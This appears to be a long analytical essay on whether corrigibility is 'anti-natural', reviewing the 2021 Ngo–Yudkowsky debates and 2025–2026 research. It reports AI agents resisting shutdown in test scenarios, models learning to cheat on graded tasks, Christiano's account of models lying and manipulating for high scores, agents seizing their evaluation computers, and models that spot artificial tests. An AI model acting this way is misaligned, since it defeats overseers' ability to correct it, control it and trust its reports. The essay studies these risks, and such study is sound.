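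If this is right, the model was imitating fiction rather than reasoning that a shutdown would interfere with its goals. Neither the original misbehaviour nor its correction would then be good evidence about whether instrumental convergence holds. The instructions may also have contributed. In the researchers' scenarios, the model starts with a strong goal, and a model that puts this goal above everything else may be following its instructions too literally. Clearer instructions would fix that, but not a goal the model had acquired in training.

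The benefits of the documents survived a further round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results, and alignment kept improving. But this round used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it isn't a direct test of Soares's prediction. It doesn't show what would happen if the rewards worked against harmlessness.

In another experiment, Chloe Li and her team tested training on reasons more directly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026) reports that they trained models on documents explaining a set of values before training them on examples of behaviour. In a demonstration, two models learned identical preferences about cheese. One was first trained on documents that explained the preferences as pro-American values, and it later favoured pro-American positions on policy. The other was first trained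 on documents that explained them in terms of affordability, and it later preferred accessible art and fashion.

Li's team then used scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down. The documents reduced harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. An existing OpenAI method reduced it only to 14% and 48%, respectively. Models that had learned rules without reasons tended to reinterpret them, for instance by arguing that their own deletion was an irreversible action of the kind a rule was meant to prevent. This resembles the legalistic planner that the 2015 paper warned about. After training on the documents, the models more often expressed acceptance of their impermanence and respect for human oversight. The result is promising for teaching models to accept shutdown, but the team didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement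 learning, and the models were much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less encouraged. He wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies what happens inside models and now spends more of its time investigating misbehaviour in training and in use. Since these models' abilities plainly do generalize, his remark supports half of what Yudkowsky told Shah. The other half would need evidence that corrigibility generalizes worse than the rest of Claude's character, and Lindsey's remark is about character in general.

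### Training on graded tasks

Yudkowsky's mechanism concerns training that rewards results, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes two experiments that come closer to it. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. It recommended theft as a way to make money and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was very good news, because if a little bad training affects behaviour everywhere, a little good training might too, and AIs might behave well even in situations unlike their training examples.

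In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on many kinds of tests, but it was no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when urged to. It complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

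If rewarding results steadily wore away a model's other commitments, these refusals should have weakened everywhere, and they didn't. This is some evidence against the mechanism at the present level of capability, though refusing to escape isn't the same as accepting a correction. But the exception is worrying, because the model's good behaviour held up best in the situations least likely to matter for a pivotal act. A company that gives an AI a hard engineering problem with a measurable target is putting it in a situation much more like a graded task than a chat.

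The two experiments also give conflicting evidence about how far the effects of bad training spread. Nobody should be very confident about how far corrigibility training will generalize, which was roughly Shah's position in 2021.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents Christiano as more worried than before. He thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think anyone can yet count on any proposed fix. His main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't come to see humans as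 obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

The incident is striking evidence that optimization generalizes, since the agents applied their skills well outside their intended task. It is weaker evidence about corrigibility, because the laser argument predicts that agents will treat people as obstacles, and by Christiano's account these agents didn't. Yudkowsky would probably say that they weren't yet capable enough to benefit from doing so.

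### What weak systems can show about strong ones

Someone could give that answer after almost any reassuring experiment. Shah anticipated this in 2021, when he suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares might be so confident because they thought experiments on controllable systems reveal almost nothing about a superintelligence. He could think of three reasons they might believe this. Weak systems might respond well to training only because they lack the core of general intelligence. They might already be misaligned and behave well to survive until they can act. Or progress might be so fast that nobody has time to study the most informative cases.

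Yudkowsky replied that people can learn something from early failures. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth College in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought. But the results with Claude and Qwen include successes, and it is harder to judge how much those should count. Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected AIs to improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn, though he couldn't say in advance which ones.

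AI has become much more capable since then. Garriga-Alonso calls the progress extremely smooth, and thinks that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Gradual progress weakens the case for a sudden turn and gives researchers more chances to notice corrigibility weakening, but they can't infer from it whether corrigibility will hold at the next level of capability.

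Researchers also cannot safely test whether corrigibility carries over by giving a more capable AI a real chance to go rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes safe inputs from "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. His plan starts by making the AI follow instructions on safe inputs, and the motivations it learns there then have to hold on dangerous ones. Researchers can imitate a dangerous situation, but a capable model may recognize the imitation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that tests that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

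So far this hasn't made the tests useless. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use. But models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2. A stronger model could accept a correction and leave its makers with less evidence about why it did.

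## What Ngo asked for and what he was given

Experiments on current models can't settle what a far more capable AI will do, so Yudkowsky's reasons for his confidence in 2021 still matter a lot. Ngo spent much of three sessions that September asking for those reasons.

### Three sessions of questions

Ngo made his first clear request about an hour into the 5 September session. Yudkowsky had just said that science and taking over the world have more in common than Ngo realized, and Ngo suggested that this was a good time to discuss what they have in common. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't had much luck explaining it to Ngo or anybody else. He said that he could barely explain quantum mechanics to some people, and that this seemed much harder.

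He offered an argument that doesn't need the explanation. If you can predict that learning the truth about a subject would move your estimate in one direction, you should move it that way now. The principle is sound, but it only helps someone who already believes the truth lies in that direction, and Ngo was asking for reasons to believe it.

Ngo then proposed two ways to make progress. He could try to state Yudkowsky's position himself, or they could compare their predictions about AI over the next few years. Yudkowsky didn't take up the second offer.

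After a break, Yudkowsky said he had been working with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on how to explain why there are deep patterns that AIs are likely to learn. He had seen how much there was to explain and was now more reluctant to go through it again in a chat. Ngo asked him three questions anyway, including what the deep patterns are. Yudkowsky said he could try to answer briefly. They discussed the other two questions first, and when Ngo reminded him some twenty minutes later, Yudkowsky answered a different part of Ngo's message.

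At the end of that day's discussion, Ngo asked whether a rough outline would be useful if the work with Cotra was still a long way from publication. Yudkowsky thought it plausibly would, but not that day, and Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky also didn't want to send Ngo the unpublished material, because readers of the log would then be unable to follow the conversation.

The main requests in Ngo and Yudkowsky's first two sessions, and in the third on 14 September, went as follows.

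| Date (2021) | What Ngo asked | What Yudkowsky replied | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Sept | What do science and taking over the world have in common? | He had failed to explain this to others, but people who don't know will be biased | Hard to teach, with an argument about bias |
| 5 Sept | How do the tasks most useful for alignment differ from proving theorems? | In science, people must judge the results, and the AI must form hypotheses about the world and plan experiments | Argument |
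| 5 Sept | What are the deep problem-solving patterns? | He could try briefly, but he didn't return to it | Postponement |
| 5 Sept | Can you summarize my position? | Probably not without making a straw man of it | Declined |
| 5 Sept | Why would paperclips be easier to train than obedience? | Rulebooks are unwieldy because reality is complicated; the rest could wait for next time | Argument, then postponement |
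| 5 Sept | Would a rough outline help in the meantime? | Plausibly, but not today | Postponement |
| 8 Sept | Where did your belief come from? | He didn't know which exercises to give people; fifty minutes later, he told the time-travel story | Hard to teach, then an anecdote |
| 8 Sept | What is the closest thing to consequentialism in humans, and how did it arise? | Humans contain fragments of it, which is why they find food in very different places | Example, with an analogy to heat engines |
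| 8 Sept | Why is a strong search hard to limit, for example with blind spots? | A superintelligence won't miss a strategy that people can see; when Ngo rephrased, general patterns are easier to find | Analogy, then argument |
| 8 Sept | How does designing nanotechnology differ from protein folding? | The question might be crucial, but he named no difference | Assertion |
| 8 Sept | What does it mean for parts of a mind to work well together? | They don't make circular trades; a cat crosses a room without tripping over itself | Analogy, with an appeal to theorems |
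| 14 Sept | What is a human's utility function defined over? | Ngo might need exercises first; then, "paths through time" | Hard to teach, then a short answer |
| 14 Sept | What has expected utility theory successfully predicted? | Everyday behaviour | Argument about evidence |
| 14 Sept | What is the hardest thing people could get an AI to do safely? | He named something they couldn't, making two identical strawberries | Concrete answer |

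Yudkowsky pointed out in November that, although he and Ngo had come with different aims, questions were often answered later in the log. This happened at least twice. He said the time-travel story was the third example, after human intelligence and evolution, and the one that made the idea of optimization click for him, which explains where his belief came from. On 14 September he gave something like an answer about nanotechnology when he said that the critical step is to invent a whole engineering discipline where you can't run many detailed simulations that take little compute. But he never returned to the deep patterns, though his first step relies on them more than on anything else Ngo asked about.

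Yudkowsky didn't see himself as refusing to explain. In Ngo's summary of the second session, Yudkowsky asked whether he could explain how he knew that a harmless nanotechnology AI wouldn't come by default, and answered that he wasn't sure he could. Yudkowsky objected that he had gone on to make a long attempt in the chat, so the summary gave a false picture of how much he would try. Ngo deleted the sentence from the summary.

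Few of these questions are about corrigibility. The question about obedience is, though Ngo preferred not to return to it on 8 September. The question about blind spots is partly about corrigibility, because he also asked why people can't train a search to have "deontological overrides". Ngo asked many times for the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, but he rarely asked how consequentialism leads to resistance to shutdown. Soares explained that connection in his notes, though Ngo hadn't asked him to.

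### Exercises nobody had written

Yudkowsky opened the 8 September session by explaining why he found all this so hard to convey. He compared it to the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students in Brazil who had learned that light becomes polarized when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but didn't realize that this applied to sunlight reflecting off water. The story ends with "Look at the water!" Yudkowsky thought people were likewise learning his words without recognizing consequentialism when they encountered it.

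Yudkowsky thought that seeing consequentialism in many places was a skill people could learn through exercises. He compared it to arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and understand at once that the order never matters, while others need to see it with apples, and then again with money. As a small child, Yudkowsky himself tried to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and believed that someone clever enough could make the answer come out as 7. He said he happened to have extra talent for seeing consequentialism, so other people would need more exercises than he had, but he didn't know which ones to give them.

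Without the exercises, he said, people behave like inventors of perpetual motion machines. You persuade an inventor that his first design won't work, and he comes back with a more complicated one. Eventually the design is so complicated that he can't follow the refutation, and nobody can convince him he is wrong.

Yudkowsky did describe an exercise for corrigibility. The teacher would ask people to invent an agent that lets you press its shutdown button without trying to make you press it, show them how each attempt fails, and then show how Stuart Russell's approach leads to the problem of fully updated deference. With luck, the students would begin to see an informal pattern, that corrigibility is contrary to the structure of things that are good at optimizing.

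Yudkowsky immediately saw that the exercise works only if the students stay within expected utility theory. He expected them to reply that they would build an agent that optimizes well without using expected utilities. To answer them, he would have to teach them why some structures in a mind make it effective, whatever formalism describes them. He had tried to write that explanation once or twice, and it hadn't been enough.

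His prediction about the students was accurate, because several later proposals for the shutdown problem give up part of expected utility theory. He treated this as an evasion, but it may be the right lesson to draw from the exercise, since designs that assume expected utility maximization may all fail because of that assumption.

The comparison with perpetual motion has a similar weakness. A physicist can reject a new machine without studying it because conservation of energy is an exact law about a measurable quantity and applies to every design. Feynman's students could have checked what they had learned by looking at the sea through a polarizing filter. Yudkowsky had no comparable law. He conceded this on 14 September, when he told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build the machine, and they wouldn't be having the debate.

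He may still have been right about teaching. Many real skills are hard to put into words. A chess master may know that a position is lost well before she can say why, though she can prove it by playing the position out. But someone who mistakes a vague idea for a deep one will also find that others don't grasp it, however often he explains it. Ngo could not tell from the conversation alone whether he was dealing with a real skill or a vague idea.

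Ngo responded by offering to stop arguing and just learn, and he mentioned an essay that recommends explaining an idea from as many angles as possible. Soares suggested that they return to the debate and point out the teaching problem whenever it came up, and they both agreed.

### Arguments he preferred not to publish

Yudkowsky also withheld some answers because he didn't want to publish ideas that might help people build AGI. On 5 September, Ngo asked what "cranking up" an AGI would involve. Yudkowsky replied that it meant running larger loops on more GPUs, but that he was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways of reaching AGI. On 25 September, Yudkowsky denied that one of his views was a simple extrapolation, as Ngo had described it. He said he had a more detailed picture, but that the world wouldn't benefit if he won debates by correctly listing everything that GPT-like systems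 still lacked. He also preferred not to argue "convincingly but wrongly". Four days later, Ngo asked how they could move forward without spreading dangerous information.

The problem came up again in a later conversation between Soares, Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky said that stating a true theory about AGI capabilities harms the world, and that an argument based on a false one is unsound.

This is a respectable reason to keep a method secret, and it may explain why he never listed the deep patterns, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share his confidence. It also applies poorly to corrigibility, because explaining why an agent would resist its off switch doesn't tell anyone how to build a more powerful AI, and MIRI had already published its failed shutdown designs in 2015.

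### The precedent of recursive self-improvement

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their 14 September session with a point Ngo had made at the end of the previous one. He thought Yudkowsky was relying too much on one very abstract idea, and had done so before. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasized *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design, and the better AI then improves it further. But AI became much more capable over the following decade without this, because companies trained larger networks on more computers. Ngo thought consequentialism was another powerful idea that might matter less in the messy real world than Yudkowsky expected.

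Yudkowsky admitted to a different mistake. He had been so occupied with Hanson's objections that he failed to notice they could be wrong for a duller reason, that ordinary scaling would be enough. He compared himself to startup founders who worry about serving a million users and then can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Their beliefs about serving a million users may still be correct. Similarly, he said, he had only claimed that self-improvement would take an AI much further once it was already quite capable, and nothing had refuted that.

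Ngo replied that such an argument has the hidden premise that nothing else will come along and make the idea much less relevant. If that premise is false, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and added that one should learn to state such premises out loud. Ngo then claimed that the argument from consequentialism to human extinction needs the same premise, and that the prospect of another surprising revolution in AI should make people doubt it, even if they can't say what the revolution will be.

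Yudkowsky thought his qualifiers already covered this. He had said that people should stay open to a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that his model didn't predict. But he asked why Ngo expected the surprise in this particular place. Expecting one specific benefit from an unknown revolution, he said, is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky said only that the probability was less than 10%, largely because nobody was prepared to take advantage of one.

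The precedent supports Ngo because it shows that Yudkowsky could be right about an idea but wrong about how much it would matter, which is a good reason to discount his confidence. It also supports Yudkowsky, because the surprise after 2008 was that powerful AI arrived by an easier route than he had expected, which gives no reason to think the next surprise will be reassuring.

### What would count as evidence

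After a break, Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savannah and they also went to the moon. Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that there weren't many, because people had already made all of the theory's deep predictions on shallower grounds.

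Yudkowsky illustrated this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. The theory does predict this, he said, even if everybody already knew it, and we could imagine organisms that wanted things associated with rolling down hills instead. In the same way, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, find some possibilities more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it.

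Ngo objected that any theory can fit what we already know. Yudkowsky said this was false if you derive the predictions validly, and Ngo replied that they were disagreeing about whether he had. Ngo said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits old data, and scientists guard against this by asking for predictions in advance. He could have understood Yudkowsky regretting the lack of such predictions, but not being unconcerned by it. Yudkowsky said he would love to have them, and also ten billion dollars. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where you try to work out which way is north and don't keep announcing that you have no map. People had only two examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and he thought they had to reason from those as well as they could.

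Soares thought they were going in circles and proposed that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find it painful to type out "epistemic helplessness", and they moved on.

Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion in the comments after MIRI published the log. Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of thing as Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect probability theory to lead to a discovery like that. He wrote that the proper question about an abstraction is how we know that a particular thing in the world comes close to it. He thought that explaining the difference properly would take a series of essays that he didn't have time to write.

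Ngo replied that he first wanted to know whether the abstraction makes sense at all. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. If Soros told him that the theory predicted some event, Ngo wouldn't know how to check. He felt the same when Yudkowsky told him what consequentialism predicts. He wrote that a full explanation would be the best remedy, and that he had asked for impressive predictions as a backup because the explanation was proving so hard. He wanted to be able to tell a well-defined idea from an evocative metaphor.

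This makes Ngo's request more reasonable than it looks in the log, where he seems to demand empirical predictions, like the existence of a new planet, from a piece of mathematics. Yudkowsky was right that no experiment can refute the theorem behind expected utility. An experiment can only show that a particular agent doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Ngo's example of a successful prediction, applications of the central limit theorem, was weak for the same reason. Yudkowsky pointed out that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction. Ngo also never said how he expected the theory to fail.

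But Yudkowsky's everyday evidence doesn't answer the question he considered the proper one. An observation supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories make it less likely. Suppose expected utility theory gives a 95% probability that somebody who sees a $50 note will pick it up, while a rival theory, in which people have gaps in their preferences or follow some rules for their own sake, gives 94%. If you began with even odds, seeing the person pick up the note would raise your confidence in expected utility theory to only about 50.3%. Yudkowsky's examples are strong evidence against the idea that minds could want anything at all, such as rolling down hills, but Ngo didn't hold that view.

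The regulation example is better, because it involves somebody getting around a restriction, as an incorrigible AI would. It is still mixed evidence, since many people obey rules that cost them money even when they could get away with breaking them. Ngo made a similar point about the instinct not to kill, which people don't seem to regard as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that this was a defect in how well humans understand their own consequentialism, not a departure from it. He had also said on 8 September that "humans are broken things", and that their oddities start to subside in people like John von Neumann. If obeying a rule counts as a defect or as a hidden means to an end, human behaviour can support the theory but can hardly count against it.

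Yudkowsky's stated standard was sensible. He said he is very confident only when he has a detailed formal theory that has made detailed correct predictions, and that otherwise he says "it sure looks like X" and watches for a miracle. By that standard, his view of corrigibility belongs in the second group. Later in the session, he also caught Ngo applying the demand for predictions unevenly. Ngo had recommended *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in which Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the economy gradually, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had wondered what detailed predictions its theories had made. Ngo didn't answer, but he did get the response to the essay that he had asked for. Yudkowsky wrote comments on it later the same day, and they open the log of his discussion with Christiano.

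### Two strawberries

Ngo had more success when he asked what Yudkowsky's model rules out. He first asked Yudkowsky to name the most impressive technology that companies would sell before AGI kills everyone. Yudkowsky called this incredibly hard to predict, but said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations. Ngo had expected something more advanced.

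A little earlier, Yudkowsky had said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. In November he called this incautious and changed "expect" to something like "would very tentatively guess". The guess was wrong, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

Ngo got an answer that he and Yudkowsky both found useful when he asked for the hardest act that people could get an AI to perform. Yudkowsky's example, which he thinks nobody can do without the world ending, was to have an AI build a nanosystem or biological system that makes two strawberries, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, and puts them on a plate. He uses this task to define a "powerful AI" when he doesn't want to argue about pivotal acts. He expected the first system that could do it to have laser-like plans. He said people would find a safer way,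 if there is one, only after the world had ended.

Ngo called the strawberry threshold "a pretty reasonable bar". It is much more definite than anything else Yudkowsky told him about where the danger begins. If an AI made the strawberries next year and everyone survived, Yudkowsky's model would be wrong. The threshold is much less useful for predicting what happens before an AI reaches it. When Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was confident humanity wouldn't pass slowly through a stage of half-capable AI, Yudkowsky replied that such a stage was allowed and that he couldn't "yell at reality" if it happened. He later added that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years of AI that dramatically increased economic output.

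Yudkowsky made the same distinction on 25 September. Ngo had written that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics and science before it became general. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with something designing nanomachines that proteins could help to build. The 2026 proof is therefore not evidence against his view.

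### Whether Ngo changed his mind

Yudkowsky also made a request that went unanswered. On 14 September he asked Ngo to name specific ways in which consequentialism might not apply. Ngo said he had some, and Soares put them on the agenda for after the break, but the dispute over predictions and a long discussion of governments took up the time. At the end Yudkowsky still wanted a session on them. Issa Rice, whose wiki summarizes the MIRI conversations, found this one frustrating to read. He thought that the two spent too much time on general principles, and that it was hard to see where Ngo's questions came from because Ngo seldom stated his own opinions.

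At the end of the session, Ngo said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He thought this might be because he hadn't had time to absorb them. Once he had, he expected his opinions to move toward Yudkowsky's, though probably not most of the way.

Eleven days later, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo wrote that he expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still far from fully general. He saw no sharp boundary between memorizing patterns and understanding, because a system that memorizes enough patterns has to start grasping what they have in common. He admitted that he had adopted this view only after seeing the GPT models, and that his earlier view was closer to Yudkowsky's. The proofs of 2026 fit his forecast about theorems, though they came from much more general systems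 than the chess and Go programs he was extrapolating from.

Some of Ngo's other predictions would fail the test he had set for Yudkowsky. For example, he claimed that a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would be superhuman at science. Nobody can breed such a species, and Ngo called it "a pretty weird thought experiment". He was at least explicit about what he expected and why.

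Ngo's view on the main question hadn't changed much. He still thought that an AI trained only to answer questions would have difficulty using its intelligence to influence the world. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from AIs trained to achieve long-term goals in rich environments, which he thought were a long way off. But he became less optimistic about governments. He had listed measures such as a joint American and Chinese AGI project, which he thought would take about as much competent effort as the Apollo programme. On reflection, he decided that these measures demanded too much to justify his optimism. Yudkowsky had heavily criticized his estimates.

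Ngo later moved closer to Yudkowsky on a related point. By early March 2024 he was writing about *shard theory*, which describes a mind as a collection of separate drives, or shards, shaped by its past rewards. Its supporters often present it as an alternative to the picture of a rational agent that maximizes expected utility. Ngo, who posts as ricraz, complained in *ricraz's Shortform* that they were so determined to rebut this picture that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. For example, he said ordinary moral feelings, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into something highly consequentialist. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that a mind becomes more coherent as its parts stop working against each other. But a mind could become coherent around a drive to accept correction, so Ngo could hold his view without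 agreeing that corrigibility is anti-natural.

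## Whether the claim has been stated so that it can be assessed

Ngo never got the full explanation he asked for, but Yudkowsky, Soares and others have put the claim into words several times, and some versions are much easier to check than others. Three tests help to compare them:

1. **Do the terms sort cases?** Two people who understand the statement should mostly agree on whether a given AI is corrigible, and on whether a given property is anti-natural.
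2. **Can someone deny one step and keep the rest?** A critic should be able to point to the step she rejects, and see what is left of the conclusion without it.
3. **Could anything people observe before a catastrophe count against it?** Evidence that arrives with the end of the world is no use to anybody.

A claim about what happens "by default" can pass all three. Suppose a baker says that soufflés collapse when transported. One soufflé surviving a bus ride wouldn't refute her, but nine out of ten surviving would.

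Yudkowsky holds other people to a similar standard. Before discussing corrigibility with Shah, he retold a story about Richard Feynman, who heard a class discussing "essential objects" and asked whether a brick was one. Everyone in the room had a different idea of what that would mean. Yudkowsky thought optimism about AI depends on the same vagueness. He said people imagine a helpful AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Shah replied that he found the stories about doom just as short of detail, especially on why the superintelligence ends up misaligned.

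The meaning of "anti-natural" can shift in the same way. Defenders can point to calculations about utility functions when asked whether the claim is true, but rely on a much broader idea about how effective minds work when asked whether it applies to trained networks.

### The wordings of 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky called corrigibility anti-natural "in a certain sense", but the rest of his sentence made a specific claim, that it is hard to find a utility function for an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. Anyone can calculate whether a proposed function meets this condition, and one that met it without other faults would count against his claim. He left out the reason a fact about utility functions should hold for a trained network, which doesn't come with one.

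Soares's notes of 12 September separate the steps of the argument most clearly. A critic can accept that working plans correct their course and that their parts fit together, and reject only the claim that an exception for the operators is unnatural. But apart from the comparison with light, Soares gave no way to tell a natural exception from an unnatural one. He also expected a phase shift before AI made laser-like plans, so good behaviour in the systems of 2021 would be little evidence against his claim.

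In November, Yudkowsky gave Shah a different account, in which corrigibility is contrary to "the overlap in the shards of inner optimization". He meant that training leaves many fragments of goal-seeking in a network, and that what they have in common becomes the part of its thinking that generalizes to powerful tasks. This is closer to real systems than a utility function is. But nobody could find the overlap inside a network, so nobody could check whether a learned habit of accepting correction was contrary to it. Yudkowsky was also tentative. He spoke of why he "suspected" and "worried" that corrigibility is anti-natural, and asked which part Shah doubted.

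The next day, Ngo recalled that whenever he thought Yudkowsky was calling something impossible, Yudkowsky would reply that it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that he meant hard "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you". This makes the claim more plausible, but it also means we can't make the observation that would settle it. Shah ran into this problem when he offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as their ideas failed. He withdrew the offer once he saw that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind might be a superintelligence killing everyone.

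There was also no official version to refute. Yudkowsky fitted his answers to each listener's doubts, which in earlier years often included whether superintelligence was possible at all. This is a reasonable way to teach, but a critic who refutes such an answer has refuted only what Yudkowsky said to one listener. Shah therefore emailed him to ask whether the argument Ngo had heard was one of several independent arguments, or his main argument with emphases chosen for Ngo. If it was the main argument, refuting it ought to change Yudkowsky's overall view a lot.

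### *AGI Ruin* and the false sum

Item 23 of *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, opens with "Corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". This wording is an improvement because it names what corrigibility is supposed to conflict with. Yudkowsky supports the claim with the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been shut down, and with MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown. He then adds that many lines of reasoning against corrigibility may first appear only at high levels of intelligence. This makes the claim harder to test, since Yudkowsky would now expect a weak AI to be obedient.

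A reader responded by proposing myopia, a preference for immediate reward so strong that the AI never gives up any reward now for more later. Such an AI could reason well about consequences and still have no motive to protect its future. Another reader replied that thinking about the long term is so useful that minds capable of it will usually come to care about the long term too. This reader thought a myopic AI was possible but very unnatural. The two readers agreed that such an AI was possible, but they could not use item 23 to settle whether it was unnatural.

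In item 24, Yudkowsky compares making a system corrigible to training it on arithmetic until it has learned the common core of the subject, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. He thinks training might achieve this on familiar problems, but that the exception would very probably break on problems far from the training set. The false sum would cause the same trouble as Soares's 2 + 2 = 5. But the comparison assumes that stopping on request contradicts the rest of what a good planner knows. Someone reading a clock can say that two hours after eleven is one without contradicting arithmetic, because she is answering a different question. The argument needs a reason to think that corrigibility is more like the false sum than the clock reading.

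### Harms's definition

Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, has given the clearest definition. He calls a goal anti-natural if achieving it requires ways of thinking that training for competence works against. Keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks helps with almost any task, so training that selects for intelligence will strengthen that habit. Thinking only about what is nearby makes an AI less competent, so training it to think that way means counteracting the pressure toward competence. Minds with anti-natural goals are possible, but they are harder to produce by known methods, and the goal may break if training puts too much weight on competence.

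Harms believes that Soares uses "anti-natural" this way and assumes that Yudkowsky does too, though he doubts he could state their view to their satisfaction. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, he called it a "godawful" name for opposition to instrumentally convergent drives, because something anti-natural in this sense can be natural in other senses.

His definition gives researchers something to measure. They could teach a model to accept corrections, then reward it only for competence, and see whether the habit fades faster than other trained habits. But the test has a loophole, because a defender can explain either result by saying that competence had too much weight if the habit breaks, or too little if it survives.

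A critic in the same comments suggested a way to close the loophole, by asking how fast the necessary effort grows. Suppose that each time the length of the tasks an AI can handle doubles, the amount of corrigibility training it needs also doubles, while the total amount of training grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten doublings, the share of training devoted to corrigibility has grown by a factor of

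(2 / 1.5)^10 ≈ 18

If that share is 0.1% today, it would reach 1.8%, which any company could afford. If it is 3% today, it would reach 54%. The critic called the model very rough, but developers could measure the real growth rates. Corrigibility would then count as anti-natural if its share has to keep rising, and people could argue about how quickly it has to rise.

The critic largely agreed with the direction of Yudkowsky's claim but rejected his confidence in it. The critic thought the evidence from language models, though it has many confounders, suggests that corrigibility declines as intelligence rises, but slowly enough to manage. The critic gave a 15% or higher chance that corrigibility gets a lot worse by the time AI has made the economy ten times larger.

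### The online resources of 2025

The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints in part, repeat the claim that corrigibility "actively runs counter to the kinds of machinery that underlie powerful domain-general intelligence". The supporting argument is essentially Soares's, that a good planner gets around obstacles, including the programmers' constraints. MIRI predicts that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably break its capability, its corrigibility, or both.

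The claim is later worded more usefully, as a question. Suppose developers train an AI not to resist being modified, and then make it much smarter. If the behaviour took hold in the first place, and most of the AI's other early preferences last, will the behaviour last too? MIRI answers "Very likely not". The assumption about other preferences separates corrigibility from training that simply generalizes badly. If an AI became far more intelligent and kept its willingness to be modified along with everything else, MIRI would have been wrong.

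The resources also distinguish cases better than earlier versions did. MIRI now wishes it had named the shutdown problem the "preference-learning problem", since the question was how an AI could take in one more yes-or-no answer from people and adjust its preferences to match. The resources list three ways this can go wrong. The AI can remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences. It can manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. Or it can work out where the learning would eventually lead and then ignore people who are urgently warning it of a mistake. One can check a design for each of these failures without deciding what is natural.

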